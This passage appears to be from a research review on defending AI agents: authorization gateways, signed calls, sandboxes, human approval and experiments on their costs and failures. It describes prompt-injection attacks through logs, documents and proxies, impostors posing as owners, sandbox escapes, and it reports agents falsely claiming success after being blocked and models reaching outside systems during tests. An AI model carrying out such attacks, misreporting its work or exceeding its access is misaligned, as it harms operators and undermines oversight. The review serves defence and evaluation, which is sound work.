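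The agent can also propose a replica count of zero in the configuration repository. The gateway allows proposals without examining their content. If a hurried engineer accepts this one, a program such as Argo CD applies it to the cluster under its own account, which the rule doesn't cover either.

A rule about the target would close both gaps. It could let only a few named staff scale a production payment service to zero, whichever account made the request. Other engineers would have to find one of those people before a legitimate shutdown.

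Even correct layers can fail together, because one team may write both rules from the same mistaken assumption, or one person may be able to change both in the same repository. A simple test is to switch off the gateway's rule in a test cluster, send the harmful request and see whether the API server refuses it. Podala Narasimha proposes such a test for every layer.

### aiAuthZ: who is asking?

Some calls are harmful only because of who requested them. aiAuthZ, a gateway that Kodathala published in July 2026, links every tool call to a message from a verified user. It runs on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials, and it works like this:

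1. The user's software signs each message with a secret key. The signature covers the user, the session, a fingerprint of the text, the time and a random number that works only once.
2. The gateway checks the signature and rejects a message that is more than five minutes old or that it has already received.
3. With each tool call, the agent must send the identifier of the latest verified message in the session. The gateway treats that message's sender as the requester.
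4. The gateway checks the requester's role, the arguments and the number of recent calls.

A hostile document can claim that the owner has approved an action, but the claim doesn't change whose message the gateway verified.

Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attacks taken from a study in which 20 researchers probed live agents for two weeks. Each model faced each attack five times, and a single dangerous call counted as a failure. Anthropic's Fable 5 refused all eight attacks. Opus 4.8, the most expensive model tested, refused four, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash refused three each. The gateway blocked every dangerous call the models made.

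As Kodathala acknowledges, the perfect score was almost inevitable because the policy reserved the dangerous tools for the owner and the test caller was not the owner. The result is still useful because it shows that a fixed rule gives the same protection whichever model a company chooses.

Kodathala compared the full design with two partial designs across nine attack scenarios. The full design blocked all nine attacks, argument rules without verified users blocked four, and delegation tokens without argument rules blocked none. The partial designs were simplified rebuilds, not the systems that inspired them. In the five attacks that only the full design stopped, a stranger posed as the owner and asked for something the owner may do. Without verified identity, argument rules must allow such a request from both people or from neither.

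Strict rules also block legitimate work. On banking tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark, Kodathala used a gateway that let two agents pay only known payees. The gateway blocked all seven calls that served the attacker, including payments and password changes. But it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the agents' success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 100% to 80%. Neither agent had let an attack succeed without the gateway, so in this small test it made the agents less useful without preventing any successful attacks.

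In an experiment resembling the log-line attack, Kodathala buried an instruction to steal data in logs of increasing length and gave them to five models. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused at about 500 tokens but attempted the theft at 4,000, 16,000 and 48,000. The gateway blocked all 12 attempts by the five models because its decision does not depend on the log.

Verifying users would not stop the attack on the checkout service, because the attacker doesn't impersonate anyone. The task comes from a genuine alert, and the planner is allowed to scale services in response, so only a rule about the replica count can block the call.

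### Authenticated Workflows: a signature on every call

*Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, February 2026) places a check at the receiving end of every interaction instead of relying on one gateway. Each agent, tool, data source and model has its own cryptographic key. The caller signs the arguments together with the name of the policy that governs the call. The receiver checks the signature, confirms the policy is the right one and then applies it.

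Policies combine by intersection, as the permissions of a user and an agent do. A call has to satisfy both the caller's rules and the resource's rules, and a ban in either blocks it. A department can therefore tighten the company's policy but not loosen it.

The system can also enforce the order of steps. When a service finishes a step, it signs a statement saying so, and the system can require that statement before allowing a later call. For example, a company could stop an agent from exporting data until another service has signed a statement that it removed the personal details. With a rule that checks only a single call, the company would have to rely on the agent's account of what had already happened.

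The signatures prevent an outsider from altering or repeating a call, but a deceived agent signs the harmful call with its own valid key. To stop the log-line attack, the policy would again have to forbid scaling to zero replicas.

Rajagopalan and Rao report that the system stopped every attack in 174 test cases and blocked no legitimate actions. The cases are 18 attack variants repeated with different agent frameworks and settings, so they cover far fewer than 174 distinct attacks. The system also blocked re-creations of two published attacks, one on OpenAI's Atlas browser and one on a GitHub tool server.

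These results assume that the agent can neither corrupt nor avoid the checks, which by default run inside the application's own process. An agent with a shell might do both. Rajagopalan and Rao answer that the receiving side would still check the call independently. That would help with a remote tool, but not with a command that the agent runs in its own container.

Delay is a weak objection to either system. Rajagopalan and Rao report that a full check of a local tool call takes under one millisecond. Kodathala reports that a decision takes at most 0.03 milliseconds, though this apparently excludes the network trip to the gateway.

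### Content classifiers and authorization rules

Kodathala gave the same eight attacks to a content classifier, a model that judges whether text is harmful. It flagged only four, because the attacks looked like ordinary requests. The same message asking the agent to delete some files is harmless if it comes from their owner but harmful if it comes from a stranger. Rajagopalan and Rao cite earlier research that put detection rates for such filters at 60–80%, but they did not test this themselves.

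The comparison slightly favors the gateway, which had a verified caller and rules that covered the dangerous tools, while the classifier had only the text. A classifier can also catch problems that authorization rules don't cover, such as an abusive reply to a customer whom the agent is allowed to email.

Kodathala also tested a defence that marks untrusted text to get the model to treat it as data. In the banking tasks, two of 20 attacks on one model succeeded with the marking and none succeeded without it, though a difference that small may be chance.

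Rajagopalan and Rao combine the methods sensibly. Their system can run a classifier after the fixed rules. The classifier can refuse a call but cannot reverse a refusal, so an attacker who fools it still cannot make a call that the rules forbid. Each check by a language model adds 150 to 500 milliseconds, so a company might run these checks only on calls that send text to outsiders.

### What each kind of control misses

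| Failure | Cluster-level limits | Per-action checks |
|---|---|---|
| A script sends data straight to an attacker's server | Network rules block the connection | Miss it, because the script doesn't call a tool |
| A script exploits a flaw in the machine's kernel | A sandbox with its own kernel can contain it | Miss it |
| A tool server secretly sends data to an unlisted address | Network rules block the connection | Miss it, because the agent's calls look normal |
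| The agent scales a service to zero with a permitted tool | Allow it | An argument rule refuses it |
| A stranger poses as the owner | Allow it | A check on the verified requester refuses it |
| The agent restarts the same service again and again | Allow it | A cap on changes stops it |
| A permitted restart makes an outage worse | Allow it | Allow it |
| The agent writes a misleading summary | Allow it | Allow it |
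| Several permitted calls add up to a harmful result | Usually allow it | Usually allow it |

Podala Narasimha considers repeated restarts and similar loops the most likely harm in practice, because they can happen without an attacker. In his example, an agent keeps restarting a service when the fault is in a database the service depends on. He limits the number of changes to each object and adds a circuit breaker, which halts the agent after repeated failures and hands the incident to a person.

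Rules about the order of calls, like those of Rajagopalan and Rao, catch some harmful combinations, but only if someone has foreseen the sequence. No written rule can determine whether a single restart is wise at a particular moment, and a misleading summary causes harm when a person believes it.

### Human approval

People can supply some of the missing judgement. An engineer may know that the database is down and that restarting the checkout service would therefore lose the orders in progress without fixing the problem.

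In Podala Narasimha's design, the gateway shows the approving engineer the requester's identity, the agent's reason, the exact arguments and a preview of the change. The approval applies only to that tool with those arguments, and it expires. A deceived agent therefore cannot use approval for a restart to scale the service to zero.

The engineer should give the agent's reason little weight, because an attacker may have supplied it through a log line. The arguments and the preview are better evidence, if a trusted component produces the preview.

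Requiring approval creates two serious problems. An agent that could repair a fault in one minute at night might have to wait ten minutes for an engineer to wake up and read the request. People who receive many requests also stop reading them, as NIST warned about approval prompts on laptops.

The number of approval requests staff receive depends on which calls need approval. Suppose an agent handles 30 incidents a day and makes 12 calls in each: nine reads, two proposals and one restart. Staff would receive 360 requests a day if every call needed approval, but 30 if only restarts did.

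Podala Narasimha sets the amount of freedom by type of action and by environment:

| Type of action | Development | Staging (final testing) | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read data | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic; a person reviews the proposal |
| Change something directly | Automatic | Automatic, with a notice to staff | Needs approval |
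| Delete something | Needs approval | Needs approval | Forbidden |

His sample rules are stricter than this plan. The gateway policy refuses a restart in a development namespace, and the admission rule stops agents from deleting workloads anywhere, even with approval. A team that copied both would have to relax them, and careless exceptions could create new security gaps.

He proposes measuring delay and fatigue by timing and counting the approvals in each incident. Until those figures exist, approval seems best suited to a few actions that are right only in some circumstances. A rule should forbid actions that are never acceptable, because a tired engineer might approve them.

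### An order for a small team

A small team cannot build all of this at once. If its agent can already spend money or delete data, the team should first cap or remove that power at the service itself. After that, a reasonable order is:

1. Give the agent its own identity and narrow, mostly read-only permissions. This needs little new software and reduces the harm from every later failure.
2. Block all network traffic that the agent doesn't need, switch off built-in tools that duplicate the controlled ones, and run generated code in a sandbox. Otherwise the agent can bypass any gateway the team adds.
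3. Move the keys to tool servers behind a gateway that refuses unlisted tools, limits the rate of calls and logs each one. Podala Narasimha suggests starting in production with tools that only read or propose. Staff should also practise shutting the agent off.
4. Add argument rules before allowing direct changes, beginning with the most expensive mistakes. The logs from the previous step show what normal calls look like, which helps the team avoid refusing legitimate ones.
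5. Require approval for the few remaining actions that need judgement. If the team does this earlier, staff will have to approve many calls that a rule could have settled.
6. Repeat the most important rules at the API server or in the service that the agent changes, and test them with the gateway's rules switched off.

Signed messages and calls can usually wait until several people or organisations share the same agents. With a single user, there is no one else whose authority an agent could misuse, and a deceived agent would sign the harmful call anyway.

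## How well have these designs been tested?

The evidence on these architectures comes from analysis on paper, experiments, deployment reports and incidents. Most of the evidence on complete architectures is analysis. The experiments usually test one or two controls at a time, and companies write the deployment reports about their own systems.

### Analysis on paper and a proposed experiment

Podala Narasimha provides a table that matches his ten threats to his layers of control, and four attack scenarios that he works through by hand, but no measurements. By his count, at least two layers address every threat, and at least one of the main controls is outside the agent's own process. The table records what he expects the controls to do, which can differ from what a given configuration does. In the log-line scenario, he relied on an admission rule that would not have applied.

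He proposes an experiment to replace these expectations with measurements. It would adapt the AgentDojo benchmark to a Kubernetes cluster:

1. Researchers pair an ordinary task, such as diagnosing a failing service, with a task that an attacker wants done, such as deleting it.
2. They hide the attacker's instruction in a log, a ticket, a configuration object or a tool description.
3. They run each pair with no controls, with prompt-level defences only, with each layer added alone, and with every layer together.
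4. For each arrangement, they record how often the agent completes the ordinary task and how often the attacker succeeds.

With seven layers, this makes ten arrangements. Testing layers only on their own would undervalue some of them. A tool gateway achieves little if the agent can call the API server directly, so it might look useless alone but still be essential in the full design. Removing one layer at a time from the full design would reveal this, but it would require testing seven more arrangements.

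The experiment would also need many different attacks. To show with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below 1%, an arrangement would have to face about 300 independent attacks and stop them all.

A single attack success rate also doesn't show why attacks fail. In *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, Han (2026) records the traffic between agent and model and sorts attacks into four outcomes. The model may refuse, start and then stop, try to carry out the instruction but be blocked by the agent's software, or succeed. If the model refuses, the attack doesn't test the software's defenses. When Fable 5 refused all eight attacks in Kodathala's tests, for example, the gateway had nothing to block. A test on a cluster would need to count separately the attacks stopped by the gateway, the network rules and the sandbox.

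### A small comparison of layers

Singh and Srinivasa ran a small experiment of this kind in November (*Where Agent Defenses Fail*, 2026). Their coding agent edits files and sometimes has to upload a report to an approved service. The project's documents contain hostile instructions to send out a secret or change a protected file.

They tested a guard, which checks each proposed tool call, and a sandbox, which blocks the network and protects certain files. In two further arrangements, a mediator outside the sandbox sends the requests that the guard has approved, much as a gateway or credential proxy would. The last arrangement also searches each request for complete lines from the file that holds the secret. These are the results for the larger of their two main sets of tasks:

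| Controls | Attack runs that caused harm | Ordinary runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, with a content check | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox alone prevented all the harm, but every ordinary task that needed the network failed. The mediator made uploads work again but also let secrets out, because the guard approved requests by destination without checking their content. The content check missed a request that contained the secret's value without the label that came before it in the file. The same check had stopped every leak in an earlier pilot with fewer tasks, so a team that relied on the pilot would have trusted the check too much.

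Singh and Srinivasa then tried a mediator that accepts only one fixed public message. It blocked both attacks, but it also blocked both legitimate uploads because the agent had written the line break in a different form. Once they allowed harmless formatting differences, both uploads arrived and both attacks still failed. This rule works for a status report with predictable wording, but the support agent could not write its replies to customers under it.

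After each of the stricter version's four refusals, the agent claimed to have published the report. These false claims did not mislead Singh and Srinivasa, because they judged every run by the files that had changed and the data that had arrived.

A follow-up test of OpenShell and SafeAgents, a separate guard product, showed a similar pattern. With OpenShell alone, none of the 12 attack runs caused harm, but only two of four ordinary runs succeeded. With SafeAgents and a mediator added, all four ordinary runs succeeded, but two of the seven attack runs that the researchers could score leaked a secret. They could not score 12 of the test's 80 runs because the model that judged suspicious calls ran out of output space before it gave a readable verdict.

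The experiments used one model and tasks the researchers had already explored, and no attacker adapted to the defences. In the main comparison, only a third of the attack runs caused harm even without controls, so the rest provide little evidence of what the controls can stop. The numbers are therefore poor estimates of real risk. The leak through the mediator is stronger evidence, because one clear example is enough to show that a request to an approved destination can still be unsafe.

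*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) gives another reason to test the real software. The researchers replayed commands that a sandbox should have refused. Of the 66 they could evaluate, five took effect, one through a genuine escape. The test disproved the researchers' assumption that a sandbox that refuses to write to a file would also refuse to delete it.

Network limits have received especially little study. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 review, lists one paper under network egress control. That paper tests filters on the content of messages between agents, not a list of permitted hosts.

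### What the limits cost

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar et al., 2026) measured how much agents are hindered by security limits, but not how many attacks those limits stop. It tested 12 coding agents on 89 command-line tasks, first with administrator rights and open internet access, then under a strict policy with no administrator rights, an allow-list of 205 domains and write access to only a few folders.

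Every agent completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its cost per task rose by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 points, while its cost per task rose by 21%. Without the seven tasks that were impossible under the policy, the drops in success rate ranged from 2.4 to 13.5 points.

Blocked agents tended to run out of time or finish with a wrong answer, and rarely gave up early. In two tasks the researchers studied closely, almost all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a tool from source code when the agent could not download it. A company should therefore set time and spending limits based on trials under its own policy.

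A company can also predict which tasks the policy will make harder by running known solutions under it before involving an agent. The agents' success rate fell only from 73.8% to 71.8% on tasks where the benchmark's own solution still worked, but from 70.3% to 54.5% on tasks where that solution broke and another was possible. The drop would probably be larger for a coding agent confined to a handful of hosts than for these agents, which could reach 205 domains.

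### Six agents with few limits

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, show what can happen when agents have few of these limits. Kodathala took his eight attacks from this study, in which researchers tried to break six agents, four running on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent ran in its own virtual machine with unrestricted shell access, saved notes, email and an account on the chat service Discord. Among the results were these:

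- Someone who was not the owner got an agent to hand over a list of 124 emails by claiming to be in a hurry, then obtained the full text of nine.
- An agent refused to reveal a Social Security number, but forwarded the whole email that contained it.
- A researcher changed their display name to the owner's. The agent noticed this in the original channel by checking the account's ID. In a new private channel it accepted the name, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and reassigned administrative access.
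- An agent saved a link to a document of rules that a researcher could edit. The researcher added hostile instructions disguised as holidays, and the agent tried to shut down other agents and removed people from the chat server.
- Two agents that a researcher had told to answer each other were still doing so at least nine days later.

The agents also resisted some attacks. One refused to follow instructions hidden in encoded text and in an image, and ignored fake administrator commands.

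Shapira and colleagues set out to show that serious weaknesses exist, not to estimate how often agents fail. They had no comparison group with stronger controls, so the study cannot show which controls would have helped. It does show that isolation alone is not enough, because in all eleven published cases the agents did the damage with access they already had, without escaping from a virtual machine.

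Checking the sender's permanent account ID would probably have stopped the impostor. A network allow-list would not have prevented the agent from handing over the emails, because the agent could use a channel it needed for its work.

### The healthcare deployment

Maiti used these cases as a list of attacks that his design for nine healthcare agents should withstand. On 11 March 2026, an AI agent with access to all nine machines audited them for exposed keys and weak settings.

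One agent's shell configuration file, which sets up the command line, contained 12 keys, including a GitHub token and cloud credentials. This was one of four high-severity findings. The others were two configuration files that any account on the machine could read, and a cloud key in another agent's shell file. Automated procedures fixed all four the same day, but less severe findings, such as tokens in workspace files, remained open. Six of the nine machines had no findings above low severity.

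The audit is good evidence that keys collect where agents can read them and that a routine scan can find those keys. It does not test the architecture, because the full Kubernetes design was still a migration target. On the newest machine image in use, credentials were still in files, and the only limit Maiti lists on outgoing traffic is DNS filtering. Credential proxies, allow-lists for each agent and gVisor were planned but not yet in place.

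Maiti reports that gVisor adds a few milliseconds to each connection, which is little compared with the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds he gives for a model's reply, but that it slows sequential file reads by 20–40%. He does not describe how he measured these figures, and none of the three machine images he compared used gVisor.

Maiti claims in his abstract that the design covers all eleven cases from *Agents of Chaos*, but in the text he claims direct protection against nine. The nine seem to include a case in which two agents helped each other and no defence was needed, which would leave eight. He matched the cases to controls on paper and did not repeat the attacks.

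For two of the eight, the impostor and the edited rules, Maiti relies entirely on labels and instructions that the model has to follow, which he calls the most brittle layer. In a third, a researcher posing as the owner had an agent email a false accusation to all its contacts. Maiti blocks email traffic to prevent this, but his operations agents may still reach Slack and Telegram, where they could post the same message.

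Maiti describes a 90-day deployment, but his dated machine images span only 34 days, from 3 February to 9 March 2026. The first image is the baseline with no hardening.

### What held and what failed at Anthropic

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, covers three products that customers already use. Code that Claude writes in the chat application runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code, a tool for programmers, runs on the user's computer in a sandbox built from operating system features. Cowork, an assistant for office work, uses a virtual machine on the user's computer.

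Anthropic reports that gVisor, the hypervisors and seccomp, a Linux filter for system calls, have been dependable. The main failures were in software that the company had written itself and in its reliance on users' judgement:

| Weak point | What went wrong | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|
| Cowork's allow-list proxy | Hidden instructions in a file made Claude upload the user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account | The proxy now accepts only the session token issued to that virtual machine |
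| Claude Code's start-up | Settings in a downloaded project could run commands before the user had agreed to trust it | Claude Code waits for the user's agreement before it reads the settings |
| Approval prompts | Users approved about 93% of them and paid less attention as the number grew | A sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84% |

An outsider disclosed the weakness in the proxy. The attack used the attacker's own key at a permitted address, which confirms that lists of permitted hostnames don't block this kind of attack. Anthropic now advises assuming that permitting a domain permits everything an agent can do there.

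The company also learned that phishing could get around the model's defences. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine work, but it included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs.

Attackers, by contrast, succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in only about 0.1% of single attempts on a prompt-injection benchmark. This was little reassurance here because the instruction came from the user, whom the model is supposed to obey. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have stopped the theft.

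Isolation caused practical problems too. Cowork's agent loop originally ran inside the virtual machine, so the whole product stopped working if the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the loop out of the machine but kept code execution inside it. The virtual machine also hides the agent from the security software that companies install on employees' computers. Administrators can export logs afterwards, but they cannot watch the agent live.

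Anthropic's account of its own failures is credible, because it had little reason to invent them. Its praise for standard isolation software is harder to assess, because the company doesn't report how many serious attacks that software withstood. Abdollahi and colleagues cite incident reviews showing that determined agents can escape containers and virtual machines.

### Incidents during model testing

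Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that several models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. According to Anthropic, the earliest incidents date from April, but the company did not begin its review or stop all cyber evaluations until 23 July. The models ran without the monitoring that Anthropic normally adds to released products.

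Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a wider check of recent internal evaluations. Reviewers found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox boundary in evaluations that used the company's own sandbox tools. They did find several configuration mistakes that models had made use of, but none led to a compromise of outside systems. In October 2026, Anthropic reported further unintended actions by Claude on real websites and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

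OpenAI had a similar incident. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company tightened its sandboxes, network access and permissions in August after an unreleased model reached external systems during a test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that the company now runs its frontier training without live internet access.

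Newer models may also be less likely to exploit such gaps. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

A simple check before each run might have revealed the open connection in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. Davidovich and colleagues ran such a check before starting the agent in every trial. A script tried to reach forbidden addresses and write to protected files, and the researchers discarded the environment if any attempt succeeded.
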